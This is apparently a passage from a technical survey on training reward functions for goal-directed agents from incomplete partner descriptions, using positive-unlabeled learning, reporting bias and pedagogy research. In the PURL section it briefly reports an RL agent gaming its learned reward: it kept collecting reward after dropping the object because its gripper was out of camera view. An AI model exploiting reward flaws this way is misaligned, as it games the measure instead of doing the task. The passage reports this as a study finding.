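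| Probability of success, *p*(*s*) | Closed-world output | Reward at threshold 0.5? | Reward at threshold *c*/2 = 0.1? | Balanced output | Reward at threshold 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | no | yes | 0.92 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | no | yes | 0.87 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | no | no | 0.76 | **yes** |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | no | no | 0.33 | no |

IMAGINE only partly balances the examples, making 20% of them positive. Using 50% would have fixed "grasp any living_thing" in the earlier calculation by raising the estimate for a real success from 0.42 to 0.74.

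The drawback is more false positives, as the third row shows, especially for rare goals. If the agent ends 1% of its episodes holding a red cat, a balanced classifier rewards every state in which the agent has more than a 1% chance of holding one. Until the network learns to tell a held cat from a nearby one, the agent could earn the reward by standing next to the cat. The threshold of *c*/2 avoids this problem, but the agent has to know *c*.

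### Estimating the mention rate

In Elkan and Noto's preferred method for estimating *c*, the agent sets aside some episodes in which the partner mentioned the goal, runs the closed-world classifier on them, and averages the outputs. These episodes are all successes, so each output should be close to *c*. In a toy problem with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, Elkan and Noto labelled 20% of the positives and estimated *c* as 0.193 from only twenty held-out examples.

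This requires outputs that are accurate probabilities, and many classifiers need further adjustment to produce them. It also assumes the successes are unmistakable. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, call this assumption unrealistic. If some successes look ambiguous, the average falls below *c* and the agent sets its threshold too low, so it would at least err toward giving rewards.

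The mention rate also lets the agent estimate how often it succeeds. If the partner mentions a goal in 4 of 1,000 episodes and *c* is 0.2, the agent probably achieved it in about 20. This works because the agent knows, for every episode, whether the partner mentioned the goal. When the positive examples come from a separate source, such as an expert's demonstrations, their number can't be used to estimate the agent's own success rate. PURL therefore relies on a guess at this rate, while an autotelic agent with a partner can estimate it from the partner's mentions.

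Elkan and Noto also used *c* to reweight the training data. This method enters each unlabeled example twice, once as a positive and once as a negative, with weights that depend on how likely the example is to be a hidden positive. They tested both methods on 2,453 protein records from a specialised database and 4,906 from a general one. They knew that 348 of the records from the general database were hidden positives. Both methods did better than the best earlier method.

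### A loss that needs no failure examples

The other approach changes the loss, and the classifier then needs the class prior rather than the mention rate. du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to calculate a classifier's error rate without a single confirmed negative. Let *A* be the share of successes that the classifier rejects and *B* the share of failures that it accepts. Its error rate is

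*ηA* + (1 − *η*)*B*.

The agent can measure *A* on the partner's mentions, but it has no confirmed failures on which to measure *B*. It can, however, measure *U*, the share of all episodes that the classifier accepts:

*U* = *η*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *η*)*B*.

Solving this for (1 − *η*)*B* and substituting gives an error rate of

2*ηA* + *U* − *η*.

Suppose the agent achieves a goal in 40% of episodes, and the classifier accepts 90% of the mentioned successes and 45% of all episodes. Real successes account for 36 of those 45 percentage points, so the other 9 must be false positives. Adding the 4 points of missed successes gives an error rate of 13%, which matches the formula.

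If the agent uses a wrong estimate *η̂*, it ends up minimising

(2*η̂* − *η*)*A* + (1 − *η*)*B*,

apart from a constant. When the estimate is half the true class prior or less, missed successes cost nothing, or even count in the classifier's favour, and the best it can do is to reject everything. du Plessis and colleagues conclude that learning is impossible in this case. An estimate of exactly 0.5 is special, because both kinds of error then get the weight 1 − *η*, whatever *η* really is. This leads to the same rule as balancing, *p*(*s*) > *η*.

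Neural networks need a smoother loss than a count of errors. The same substitution works for the logarithmic loss used earlier. Writing *M* for the episodes in which the partner mentioned the goal and *E* for all episodes, the loss becomes

*η* E<sub>M</sub>[−log *D*] + E<sub>E</sub>[−log(1 − *D*)] − *η* E<sub>M</sub>[−log(1 − *D*)].

The middle term counts every episode as a failure, including the successes. The last term subtracts the amount those successes are expected to have added, estimated from the mentioned ones. On average, the total equals the loss the agent would calculate with complete labels, so it is called the unbiased risk.

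With unlimited data, the classifier that minimises this loss outputs *η̂* · *p*(*s*) / *η*, up to a maximum of 1. If the estimate *η̂* equals *η*, the output is *p*(*s*) and the mention rate has no effect. A skilled agent achieves "grasp any living_thing" in about 39% of episodes, so an estimate of 0.39 gives a clear success the full score of 1. An estimate of 0.1 gives it 0.26, and the agent misses the reward.

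### Which episodes belong in the unlabeled data

The middle term must include both mentioned and unmentioned episodes. It is easy to leave out the mentioned ones because they are confirmed successes, but doing so makes the proportion of successes in the pool lower than the formula requires. If the agent succeeds in 40% of episodes and the partner mentions 80% of these successes, only 12% of the unmentioned episodes are successes.

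Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that earlier comparisons had often made this mistake. Putting the positives back raised the unbiased method's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9% on one version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. None of the seventeen algorithms they compared was best overall, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

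IMAGINE's rule for when to stop training favours classifiers that predict the partner's habits. Positive-unlabeled learning offers an alternative, which is to choose the classifier with the lowest error under du Plessis and colleagues' formula, calculated on held-out episodes. If the class prior is unknown, classifiers can be compared by how well they rank the mentioned episodes above the unlabeled ones. With random omissions and enough data, this also picks the classifier that best ranks successes above failures, although a good ranking doesn't guarantee that successes score above 0.5.

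### Why deep networks need a correction

The subtracted term in the unbiased risk can make the loss negative when a network is flexible enough to memorise its examples. Suppose *η* is 0.4 and the network outputs 0.99 for every episode that the partner mentioned and 0.01 for every other episode. Ignoring the few mentioned episodes in the middle term, the three parts of the loss are about 0.004, 0.010 and −1.842, for a total of −1.83. A real loss can't be negative, but training would push the network further in this direction, because outputs of 0.999 and 0.001 lower the total to −2.76. The network would learn to recognise only the successes that the partner mentioned and would miss all the others.

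Kiryo and colleagues fixed this with a small change. The last two terms together estimate the loss on real failures, which can't be below zero, so they don't let the estimate fall below zero either:

*η* E<sub>M</sub>[−log *D*] + max{0, E<sub>E</sub>[−log(1 − *D*)] − *η* E<sub>M</sub>[−log(1 − *D*)]}.

In practice, their algorithm checks the second part on each training batch. If it has become negative, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again, which undoes some of the memorising. As a result, a network that accepts the mentioned episodes must also accept some unlabeled ones, most likely those that resemble the mentioned episodes.

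In tests on four datasets, with 1,000 positive examples each, the unbiased version overfitted on all four and the non-negative version did not. On three of the datasets, the non-negative version also beat ordinary training with a limited number of real negatives.

The researchers then tested the non-negative version with class priors between 80% and 120% of the true value. Estimates that were too low did more harm than estimates that were too high, and on CIFAR-10 the highest setting worked best. The researchers suggest that a high estimate counteracts the remaining overfitting. For an agent that may miss rewards, a high estimate seems safer than a low one.

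### PURL's experiments with an expert's demonstrations

Xu and Denil tested this non-negative loss on three simulated tasks. In *walker*, a two-legged figure has to move forward. In *lifting*, a robot arm has to pick up a banana-shaped object from a tray, and in *stacking* it has to put a red cube on a blue one. The reward function received only camera images, while the policy also received exact positions, so that differences in performance would mostly reflect the quality of the rewards. They ran five trials of each method.

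One set of experiments used states from 50 expert demonstrations, or 200 for stacking, as positive examples and the agent's own states as unlabeled examples. The baseline was GAIL, a standard form of adversarial imitation that labels all the agent's states as failures. Every method nearly matched the expert on the walker task. On lifting, plain GAIL learned nothing, and GAIL with heavily altered training images did better, but the positive-unlabeled version learned faster and came close to the expert. It was also well ahead on stacking, though still short of the expert.

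The most useful measurement of missed rewards comes from expert demonstrations that the reward function never trained on. These are all real successes, so a good reward function should accept them. On lifting, GAIL accepted fewer of them as the agent improved, although it still accepted the demonstrations it had trained on. It had learned to recognise particular demonstrations instead of success. The positive-unlabeled version kept accepting all the held-out demonstrations, and both methods rejected held-out failures.

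Xu and Denil then varied the class prior on the lifting task. With a low value, the reward function classified nearly everything as a failure, and with a high value, nearly everything as a success. A value of 0.5 led it to classify both held-out sets correctly and also produced the best policy.

This may not be entirely a coincidence. A class prior of 0.5 is more than half the true value unless the agent always succeeds, so it avoids the worst case that du Plessis and colleagues identified. But it also implies the balanced rule, and GAIL's loss is already balanced, so with unlimited data the two methods would use the same dividing line between success and failure. The positive-unlabeled version's advantage therefore probably comes mostly from limiting what the network can memorise, and partly from giving clear successes higher scores.

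### Too much reward or too little

In another set of experiments, Xu and Denil started with a reward model trained on states with known rewards, which covered only part of what the agent might encounter. They therefore added a discriminator, a second classifier that estimates whether a state is similar enough to the known ones for the reward model's prediction to be reliable. If the discriminator's output is 0.5 or less, the agent gets no reward. For the discriminator, a "positive" state is one whose true reward is known, whether or not the agent succeeded.

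They compared no discriminator, one that treats all the agent's own states as negative, and one that treats them as unlabeled. Their measurements on lifting show opposite errors:

- Without a discriminator, the agent received far too much reward. The reward model had never seen evidence against unfamiliar states, and the policy learned to seek out those it overrated. One agent dropped the object but kept collecting rewards because its gripper was out of the camera's view.
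- With the agent's states as negatives, it received far too little. The discriminator learned to reject whatever came from the agent, including states where the prediction was correct.
- With the agent's states as unlabeled examples and a class prior of 0.5, the errors were smallest and the policy was about as good as one trained on the true rewards.

The non-negative correction was essential on lifting. Without it, the positive-unlabeled discriminator did no better than the other baselines. On stacking, the agent with the positive-negative discriminator at first did as well as the one with the corrected discriminator, but it then got worse while the other went on to solve the task. This fits the idea that wrong labels do more harm as an agent improves.

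An agent with a partner can make the same two errors, and PURL's results suggest that a workable compromise between them is possible, even with a rough class prior. However, PURL's tasks each had a single goal, and the positive examples did not come from a partner's descriptions of the agent's own episodes.

### ORIL: one success in sixteen

A later experiment comes closer to such a partner. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) present ORIL, a system that learns a reward function from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, uses it to add rewards to all of them, and trains a policy without any new practice. They train the reward function with the unbiased loss, without the non-negative correction, and limit memorising in other ways, such as altering the training images.

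Each of the four tasks with a simulated robot arm had 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful. Each successful episode had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a labeled demonstration. All other episodes, including most of the successes, went into the unlabeled set. This is equivalent to a partner who mentions one success in sixteen, chosen at random. The class prior was again 0.5 throughout, probably about twice the true share of successful episodes.

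The table gives average scores over three runs for two of the tasks. Each episode has 400 steps, and an agent scores one point for each step in which the task is solved.

| Source of the rewards | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used directly: 1 in demonstrations, 0 elsewhere | 58 | 208 |
| Reward function trained with unlabeled episodes as failures | 173 | 232 |
| Reward function trained with the positive-unlabeled loss | 214 | 257 |
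| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

The first row shows what would happen if a reward function memorised closed-world labels exactly. Training a reward function on the same labels greatly improves performance on the sliding task, because the network generalises from the demonstrations to similar episodes. The positive-unlabeled loss adds a smaller but worthwhile gain, though the agent still performs well below the one with true rewards on the sliding task.

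ORIL also trains its reward function on only half of the unlabeled episodes, while its policy trains on all of them. If the reward function trains on an episode as a failure, it may just repeat that label when it later evaluates the same episode. Other agents could copy this simple precaution. IMAGINE's policy also learns from stored episodes, and its reward function may have trained on many of them.

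### One label per image

Neither PURL nor ORIL has to deal with many overlapping goals. For that, the nearest controlled test is in image recognition. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, took four fully labelled collections of images and kept one randomly chosen correct label for each image, the same set-up that Kim and colleagues later used to test their filter. They then compared several ways of handling the missing labels:

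- "Assume negative" is closed-world labelling.
- "Weak negatives" reduces the weight of each assumed negative, so that together they count as much as the one known positive. On average, this is the same as drawing one random negative per image, as in the adapted version of Fake Conditioning.
- "Label smoothing" moves every training target slightly towards the middle, from 1 to 0.95 and from 0 to 0.05.
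- "Expected positives" uses no assumed negatives. It trains on the known positives and penalises the network if the average number of labels it predicts per image differs from the true average.
- ROLE, short for "regularized online label estimation", adds a running estimate of every missing label, which it improves together with the classifier.

The scores are mean average precision. The researchers trained all layers of the network, and in the last two rows they first trained only the final layer and then the rest.

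| Labels or method | VOC | COCO | NUS-WIDE | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 89.1 | 75.8 | 52.6 | 32.1 |
| One positive, all true negatives | 87.1 | 70.5 | 46.9 | 21.3 |
| One positive, one true negative | 83.2 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 17.9 |
| Assume negative | 85.1 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| Weak negatives | 86.5 | 64.8 | 46.3 | 20.3 |
| Label smoothing | 86.7 | 66.9 | 44.9 | 17.9 |
| Expected positives | 85.5 | 63.3 | 46.0 | 20.0 |
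| ROLE | 87.9 | 66.3 | 43.1 | 15.0 |
| Label smoothing, final layer first | 86.5 | 69.2 | 50.5 | 16.6 |
| ROLE, final layer first | 88.2 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 16.8 |

The second row separates two effects of a terse partner, because its wrong labels have been removed but positive ones are still scarce, much as with Oracle Filtering in BabyAI. On COCO, assuming negatives lowers the score by 11.7 points compared with full labels. Wrong labels account for 6.4 of those points and missing positives for the other 5.3. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs with about 31 true attributes per image, wrong labels account for only 2.2 of the 13 lost points. When a partner leaves out nearly everything, correcting the labels may not help much, because the agent has too few examples of success.

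The third row shows that a few correct labels, even when they include explicit negatives, can be less useful than a much larger number of mostly correct ones. A classifier trained on one confirmed positive and one confirmed negative per image has no wrong labels in its training data, yet it did worse than "assume negative" on three of the four collections.

Training the final layer first helped a lot on COCO and NUS-WIDE. Cole and colleagues suggest that wrong labels do more damage when they can alter the features the rest of the network depends on. IMAGINE might benefit from a similar precaution, since it learns its sentence representation and its reward function from the same labels.

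These scores probably understate the danger of missed rewards, because mean average precision depends only on ranking. If omissions are random, every true label's score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A classifier could therefore score well even if it never produced an output above 0.5. The researchers also tuned each method on fully labelled validation images, which an agent with a terse partner would not have.

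Later work supports the general approach. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) derives an unbiased risk for this setting, similar to the one for a single goal, and concludes that one positive label per example is enough to train a classifier for many labels.

### A class prior for every goal

An agent in Playground would need a class prior for each of its 192 known sentences to use positive-unlabeled learning. For a skilled agent, these priors might range from 39% for "grasp any living_thing" to well under 1% for "grasp red cat".

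The class priors also change over time. Xu and Denil point out that their prior should rise as the policy improves, but they kept it fixed and left a running estimate to future work. A fixed prior could be a serious problem for an agent with a partner. If the agent estimates the prior for "grasp any living_thing" when it succeeds in 5% of episodes and never updates it, the estimate will be too low once the agent succeeds in 10%. The agent would then miss the reward even for clear successes.

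Keeping the estimate current should be easier with a partner than with an expert, because new mentions arrive along with new episodes. The agent can count the mentions in its memory and divide by the mention rate. But these counts are very noisy for rare goals. If the agent expects four mentions in 1,000 episodes, it has about a 24% chance of getting two or fewer, which would make the estimate half the true value or less. With 20 expected mentions, the chance of underestimating by that much is about 1%.

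The agent could use 0.5 for every goal to be safe, but this would produce many false positives for rare goals. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) attempts to design a better non-negative loss for cases where one class is much more common than the other, as would be true for most of an agent's goals.

An agent could also ask its partner to describe five episodes exhaustively, and repeat this occasionally as the agent improves. It could then estimate the average number of achieved goals per episode, though not a separate class prior for each goal. Cole and colleagues found that ROLE worked about as well when they estimated the average number of labels per image from five fully labelled images.

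A partner who names some failures would also help. Xu and Denil give a version of the loss that combines confirmed successes, confirmed failures and unlabeled examples, but did not test it. The failures a partner chooses to name won't be typical of all failures. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) presents a method for this situation that estimates how much weight each example should get. The method improved results on several standard datasets.

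### When omissions follow a pattern

All of these corrections assume that the mentioned successes are a random sample of all successes. Elkan and Noto say that progress is impossible without some assumption about which positives get labels. The random-sample assumption is unlikely to hold for a human partner, since people tend to mention some things much more readily than others.

Even a partner who picks one true sentence at random breaks the assumption slightly. If the agent ends an episode in the bottom left corner with nothing in its gripper, few sentences are true, so the partner is fairly likely to say "go bottom left". If the agent is also holding a red cat, at least six other sentences are true, so the partner is less likely to pick that one. The mention rate for a goal therefore depends on what else the agent has done.

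Stronger habits cause bigger errors. Suppose the agent grasps large and small objects equally often, and the partner mentions 40% of the large grasps but only 2% of the small ones. A perfectly fitted closed-world classifier outputs 0.4 for a large grasp and 0.02 for a small one. Most mentioned grasps involve large objects, so Elkan and Noto's method would estimate the mention rate at about 0.38 and set the threshold at half that, 0.19. The agent would get its reward for every large object and miss it for every small one. Using the true average mention rate of 0.21 would not help, because the threshold would still be about 0.1, above the 0.02 output for small grasps.

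The class prior would also be wrong. If the agent succeeds in 10% of episodes, the partner mentions the goal in 2.1% of all episodes, and dividing by 0.38 gives an estimated prior of 5.5%. This is just above the level at which the loss would favour rejecting everything.

One of PURL's experiments is somewhat encouraging. Xu and Denil changed the shapes of the irrelevant objects on the tray, so that the expert's demonstrations looked different from anything the agent could do. The positive-unlabeled versions still beat the alternatives. But this difference affected all the demonstrations equally and was unrelated to the task, so the experiment did not test what happens when one kind of success is hidden and another is visible.

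Researchers have proposed several weaker assumptions. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most positive-unlabeled data has some selection bias, often because people label the easiest or most obvious cases. They replace the constant *c* with a separate probability for each example. In the case above, the agent would divide its output by 0.4 for large objects and by 0.02 for small ones, and would get both rewards. Bekker et al. found that allowing for a possible bias improved classifiers even when the exact pattern of the bias was unknown.

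Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, avoid estimating all these probabilities. They make a more general assumption about how positives get their labels and adjust the classifier's threshold accordingly. Their method gave better predictions than earlier methods and took less time.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, go further and allow the labeled positives to be completely unrepresentative. Their method requires unlabeled data from two settings, one that matches the labeled positives and one where the classifier will be used. The negative examples must also look the same in both settings. An autotelic agent would have trouble meeting this condition because its failures change as it learns. Early on, it mostly fails by wandering about, and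 later by grasping the wrong object.

An agent that can ask yes-or-no questions might not need any of these assumptions. It could measure the mention rate directly by asking about randomly chosen past episodes and comparing the answers with what the partner originally said. With enough answers, it could also tell whether the rate differs between large and small objects. For rare goals, it would again have to choose its questions selectively and correct for that selection when calculating the rate.

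## What people leave out: image labels and teaching

Correcting for unmentioned goals is easiest when the partner omits true sentences at random. But people's omissions follow patterns, which researchers have measured in written text and photo captions. Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out, and experiments with children show some of the conditions for this.

### Why the obvious goes unsaid

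In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. People write "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". A program that extracted general knowledge from text concluded nearly a million times that people can have eyes, but it reached the same conclusion about spleens fewer than 1,600 times.

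Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People don't talk about "a man with two legs", because listeners assume he has two. They also choose what to mention by how much they care about it. They may mention a stranger's brown hair, even though brown hair is common, and leave out a scratch on the stranger's arm.

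The maxim matters most for sentences that follow from other sentences. Gordon and Van Durme describe research at Oregon State University on facts that usually imply other facts. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen is less likely to add that the person was born in Canada, but quite likely to mention that the person was born in Egypt, if so. Similarly, a partner who has said "grasp red cat" has little reason to add "grasp any cat", and the more obvious the implication, the more often the partner will leave it out.

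An agent could try to learn such implications. Gordon and Van Durme also discuss a system that learned rules from incomplete facts, such as that people born in a country are usually its citizens. Texts often mention where someone was born but omit their citizenship. But a partner who gives one sentence per episode never states "grasp red cat" and "grasp any cat" together, so the agent would have to compare separate episodes that ended in similar states.

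### How much captions leave out

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, measured omissions in the captions of COCO, the collection of everyday photographs mentioned earlier. Each photograph has five captions, and separate labels record which objects from 80 categories are present. They could match 73 of these categories to words in the captions, and they counted an object as mentioned if at least one of the five captions named it.

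Even with five captions, the most neglected category was mentioned only about half as often as it appeared. If the five writers omitted it independently, each mentioned it only about 13% of the time, since 1 − 0.87<sup>5</sup> is about 0.5. They probably agreed somewhat on what was worth mentioning, so the rate for a single writer could be between 13% and 50%. Other categories were mentioned more often, but these are all common physical objects, which should be easier to remember to mention than the fact that a cat is a living thing.

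The omissions also followed patterns. In many of the neglected categories, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. This resembles the invented partner who mentioned 40% of large grasps and 2% of small ones, although the real differences may be less extreme. People also often leave out typical properties. In an example from Misra and colleagues, people described a yellow scooter as yellow but did not describe a bunch of yellow bananas that way, so a classifier trained on such labels could learn that bananas aren't yellow.

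### Presence and mention as two factors

To correct for this, Misra and colleagues train two classifiers for each word. One estimates whether the thing is present in the image, and the other estimates whether a person would mention it. Let *I* be the image, *z* be 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is absent, and *y* be 1 if the person mentions it. The probability of a label is then

*h*(*y* | *I*) = *r*(*y* | *z* = 1, *I*) · *v*(*z* = 1 | *I*) + *r*(*y* | *z* = 0, *I*) · *v*(*z* = 0 | *I*).

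Here *v* is the presence classifier and *r* is the mention classifier. The training data contain only *y*, so the loss compares *h* with what people wrote. The value of *z* remains unknown.

The same equation works for a state *s* and a goal sentence *g*. With an accurate partner, the second term disappears:

P(partner mentions *g* | *s*) = *m*(*s*, *g*) · *p*(*s*, *g*).

This is Elkan and Noto's formula with a mention rate *m* that can vary with both the state and the sentence. The agent trains the product of *m* and *p*, the probability of success, to predict mentions, but takes its reward from *p* alone.

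Suppose the agent is holding a red cat, the reward function gives "grasp any living_thing" a probability of 0.95, and the partner doesn't mention it. Closed-world labelling produces a loss of −log(0.05), or about 3.0, which pushes the probability down sharply. If the mention classifier has learned that the partner says this sentence one time in six, the predicted probability of a mention is 0.16 and the loss is about 0.17. The reward function then changes little, because the partner's silence is roughly what the agent expected.

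### What the split achieved

Misra and colleagues trained on about 80,000 COCO images and tested on 20,000 others, using the 1,000 most common caption words. They also used about 89,000 Flickr photographs with user-added tags. In both cases they added the split to an existing system for predicting caption words. The scores are mean average precision.

| Test | Existing system | Presence output | Mention output |
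|---|---|---|---|
| Objects really present, 73 COCO categories | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| Words people used in COCO captions | 34.0 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| Tags people used on Flickr | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

The Flickr scores nearly doubled, but the test counted a photograph as positive only if a user had tagged it. These scores therefore measure how well the system predicts people's tags. Only the first row tests whether it recovered what people left out. A system trained on the true object labels scored 76.3, so the presence output closed about a quarter of the gap to that score. The mention output did almost as well, which suggests that most of this gain came from better training of the shared network rather than from separating the two outputs. Misra and colleagues point out that these 73 categories have less label noise for large objects than the full set of words.

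Another comparison tested whether a single mention rate per word would be enough. When the mention classifier did not receive the image, the presence output scored 34.2 on the captions, barely above the existing system's 34.0. When it did, the score was 35.1. The benefit of the split therefore depended on letting the mention rate vary between images. Extra parameters alone can't explain the improvement, because a version of the existing system with as many parameters did no better than the original.

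### When the two factors can't be separated

The data contain only the product of *m* and *p*, so a low mention count can mean either that success is rare or that it is common but the partner rarely mentions it. In the invented example below, the agent's view of its gripper is either clear or partly blocked, and the objects are either large or small. All three explanations predict the observed mentions perfectly.

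| View and object | Share of episodes with a mention | Agent always succeeds when the view is clear | Partner mentions every large grasp | Mention rate is always 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, large | 0.40 | *p* = 1, *m* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.4, *m* = 1 | *p* = 1 |
| Clear, small | 0.10 | *p* = 1, *m* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4, *m* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.25 |
| Blocked, large | 0.20 | *p* = 0.5, *m* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.2, *m* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 |
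| Blocked, small | 0.05 | *p* = 0.5, *m* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2, *m* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.125 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the agent gets a reward under the first explanation for every grasp it can see clearly. Under the second it never gets one, and under the third it gets one only for large objects in clear view.

The agent could tell which explanation is correct if it had two pieces of outside knowledge. If it knows that an object's size affects only what the partner mentions, it can reject the third explanation. If it also knows for certain that it succeeded in some states, it can reject the second. It could learn of such states from yes-or-no answers or a few exhaustively described episodes. Without this knowledge, more descriptions from the same partner won't help, because they only make the first column of numbers more accurate.

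Misra and colleagues had no such states and relied on the system's design. They fixed the mention classifier for the first two of four passes through the data, so that "present" and "mentioned" meant the same thing, and then let it learn. In their best version, the presence classifier also combines evidence from 144 overlapping regions of the image, while the mention classifier uses an average over the whole image. This probably encourages the presence classifier to detect the object and the mention classifier to respond to the context, but nothing guarantees it.

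The split is most likely to fail for sentences the partner rarely says, which is where it is most needed. If a partner almost never says "living_thing", a network can fit the data most easily by giving that sentence a low probability everywhere. It could do this by lowering either factor, but lowering one of them would damage the reward function.

### Children who notice what a teacher leaves out

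Treating an omission as evidence is often sensible. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that a knowledgeable, helpful teacher would show a learner everything a toy can do, so when the teacher stops, the learner can take that as a sign that there is nothing more to find. They tested this on 85 children aged four to six at a science museum, using a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection.

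One group watched an adult say she would show them how the toy worked and then make it squeak. In a second group, the adult did the same but then immediately broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third, she pretended to have just found the toy and to make it squeak by accident. The last group saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy alone.

| What the adult did | Other functions found, out of 3 | Different kinds of action | Playing time |
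|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 0.72 | 4.00 | 119 s |
| Taught it, then interrupted herself | 1.30 | 5.30 | 180 s |
| Seemed to find it by accident | 1.20 | 5.90 | 133 s |
| Demonstrated nothing | 1.15 | 6.15 | 206 s |

All but the last group saw the same squeak, but the children explored less only when the adult seemed to know the toy and to have finished explaining it. They reasonably inferred that the toy did nothing else, but the adult had deliberately left out three functions.

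In a second experiment, 64 children of about the same age received the lesson themselves, overheard it, or watched the adult make the toy squeak for her own amusement. On average, children found 0.50 other functions when taught directly, 0.75 when they overheard a lesson to another child, 1.31 when they overheard a lesson to their parent, and 1.00 when the adult was amusing herself. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children expect a lesson for another child to suit them too, but don't expect this of a lesson for an adult. Part of the difference may also come from children paying less attention when the adult taught a parent.

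This matters for agents that learn from captions or crowd workers' descriptions. People write these for other adults and leave out what adults already know. An agent that treats such descriptions as complete lessons written for it makes a mistake that these children seem to have avoided.

In a newer experiment, the adult acts more like a partner who describes what the agent has done. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 children aged four to six with a similar toy. In one condition, the child discovered a function alone, and the adult then said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children later tried an average of 5.75 kinds of action, close to the average of 6.09 for children who heard only "Super". Children who watched the adult demonstrate a function and heard the same comment tried 4.44. The comment alone seems to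 have limited exploration much less than the demonstration did, although in a separate analysis, children who heard the comment tried fewer kinds of action overall. Perhaps children take a remark about their own discovery as feedback on one action rather than as a full account of the toy.

### Learning that a partner is incomplete

Children can also adjust to a teacher who leaves things out. Gweon, Schulz and colleagues studied this in 2014 in two experiments described in MIT News' *The whole truth*. In the first, children aged six and seven explored a toy until they knew all its functions. Some children's toy had four functions, while others' had only one, a wind-up mechanism. The children then watched a puppet teach another puppet only the wind-up mechanism, and rated the teacher's helpfulness from 1 to 20. Those who knew about the other three functions gave much lower ratings, even though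 what the teacher had shown was true.

In the second experiment, with six-year-olds, the same teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy that had four. Children who knew the teacher had left out functions of the first toy explored the new one much more thoroughly than those who had seen a complete demonstration of the first. They used what they had learned about the teacher to interpret the teacher's silence about the new toy's other functions.

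Gweon and Asaba (2018) found that younger children, aged four and five, gave lower ratings to a teacher who left out functions only if they had first seen a teacher who showed them all. Adults make finer distinctions. In *Not by number alone*, participants' ratings of teachers across 15 conditions reflected how many functions the teacher had shown and how valuable those functions were. The paper's model scores teachers by how carefully they chose what to show, given what they knew.

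An autotelic agent could make a similar adjustment. If two episodes end in essentially the same state and the partner describes one as "grasp red cat" and the other as "grasp any cat", at least one description was incomplete. The agent could then lower its estimate of the mention rate and stop treating that partner's silence as failure. But it would have to recognise that the states are alike in every way that matters to the sentences, which is part of what it is trying to learn. Children in the 2014 experiments had an easier task because they had already seen what the toy could do.

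### A listener who reasons about the speaker

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, build on a formal model of such inferences called the Rational Speech Acts framework. It has three parts:

1. A literal listener *L*<sub>0</sub> considers every state *w* in which the utterance *u* is true.
2. A speaker *S*<sub>1</sub> chooses among the possible utterances with probability proportional to exp(β*U*(*u*, *w*)). The usefulness *U* is normally log *L*<sub>0</sub>(*w* | *u*), which is higher for utterances that make the true state more likely to a literal listener. A larger β means a more careful choice.
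3. A pragmatic listener *L*<sub>1</sub> works backwards from the speaker's choice, with *L*<sub>1</sub>(*w* | *u*) proportional to *S*<sub>1</sub>(*u* | *w*) · *P*(*w*).

Sumers and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who says she ate some of the cookies. Suppose she was equally likely to have eaten all of them or only part, and could have said either "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "some" still gives each possibility 50%. But if Alice ate all of them and β is 1, she would say "all" two times in three and "some" one time in three. If she ate only part, she would have to say "some". A listener who takes this into account puts the probability that she left a few at 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. With β at 4, it rises to about 94%.

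Under this model, the omission of a sentence can be evidence of failure if the sentence is more specific than what the partner said, but not if it is more general and already follows from what the partner said. Closed-world labelling misses this distinction. If a partner who could have said "grasp red cat" says only "grasp any cat", the cat is probably not red, by the same reasoning as with the cookies. But if the partner says "grasp red cat", the omission of "grasp any cat" is not evidence of failure, because grasping a red cat already means grasping a cat.

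The literal listener must already know which sentences are true in which states. Sumers and colleagues assume this knowledge, although they note that other methods can learn word meanings or allow for uncertainty about them. The assumption is a problem for an agent that is still learning what "living_thing" means, because the reward function is supposed to provide those meanings.

Their own version changes the speaker's aim from informing the listener to increasing the listener's future rewards. The setting is mushroom picking, where a mushroom's value depends on its colour and pattern. A speaker can either name a mushroom to pick or state the value of one feature, such as blue. The speaker's usefulness is

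(1/*H*) · *U*<sub>present</sub> + (1 − 1/*H*) · *U*<sub>future</sub>,

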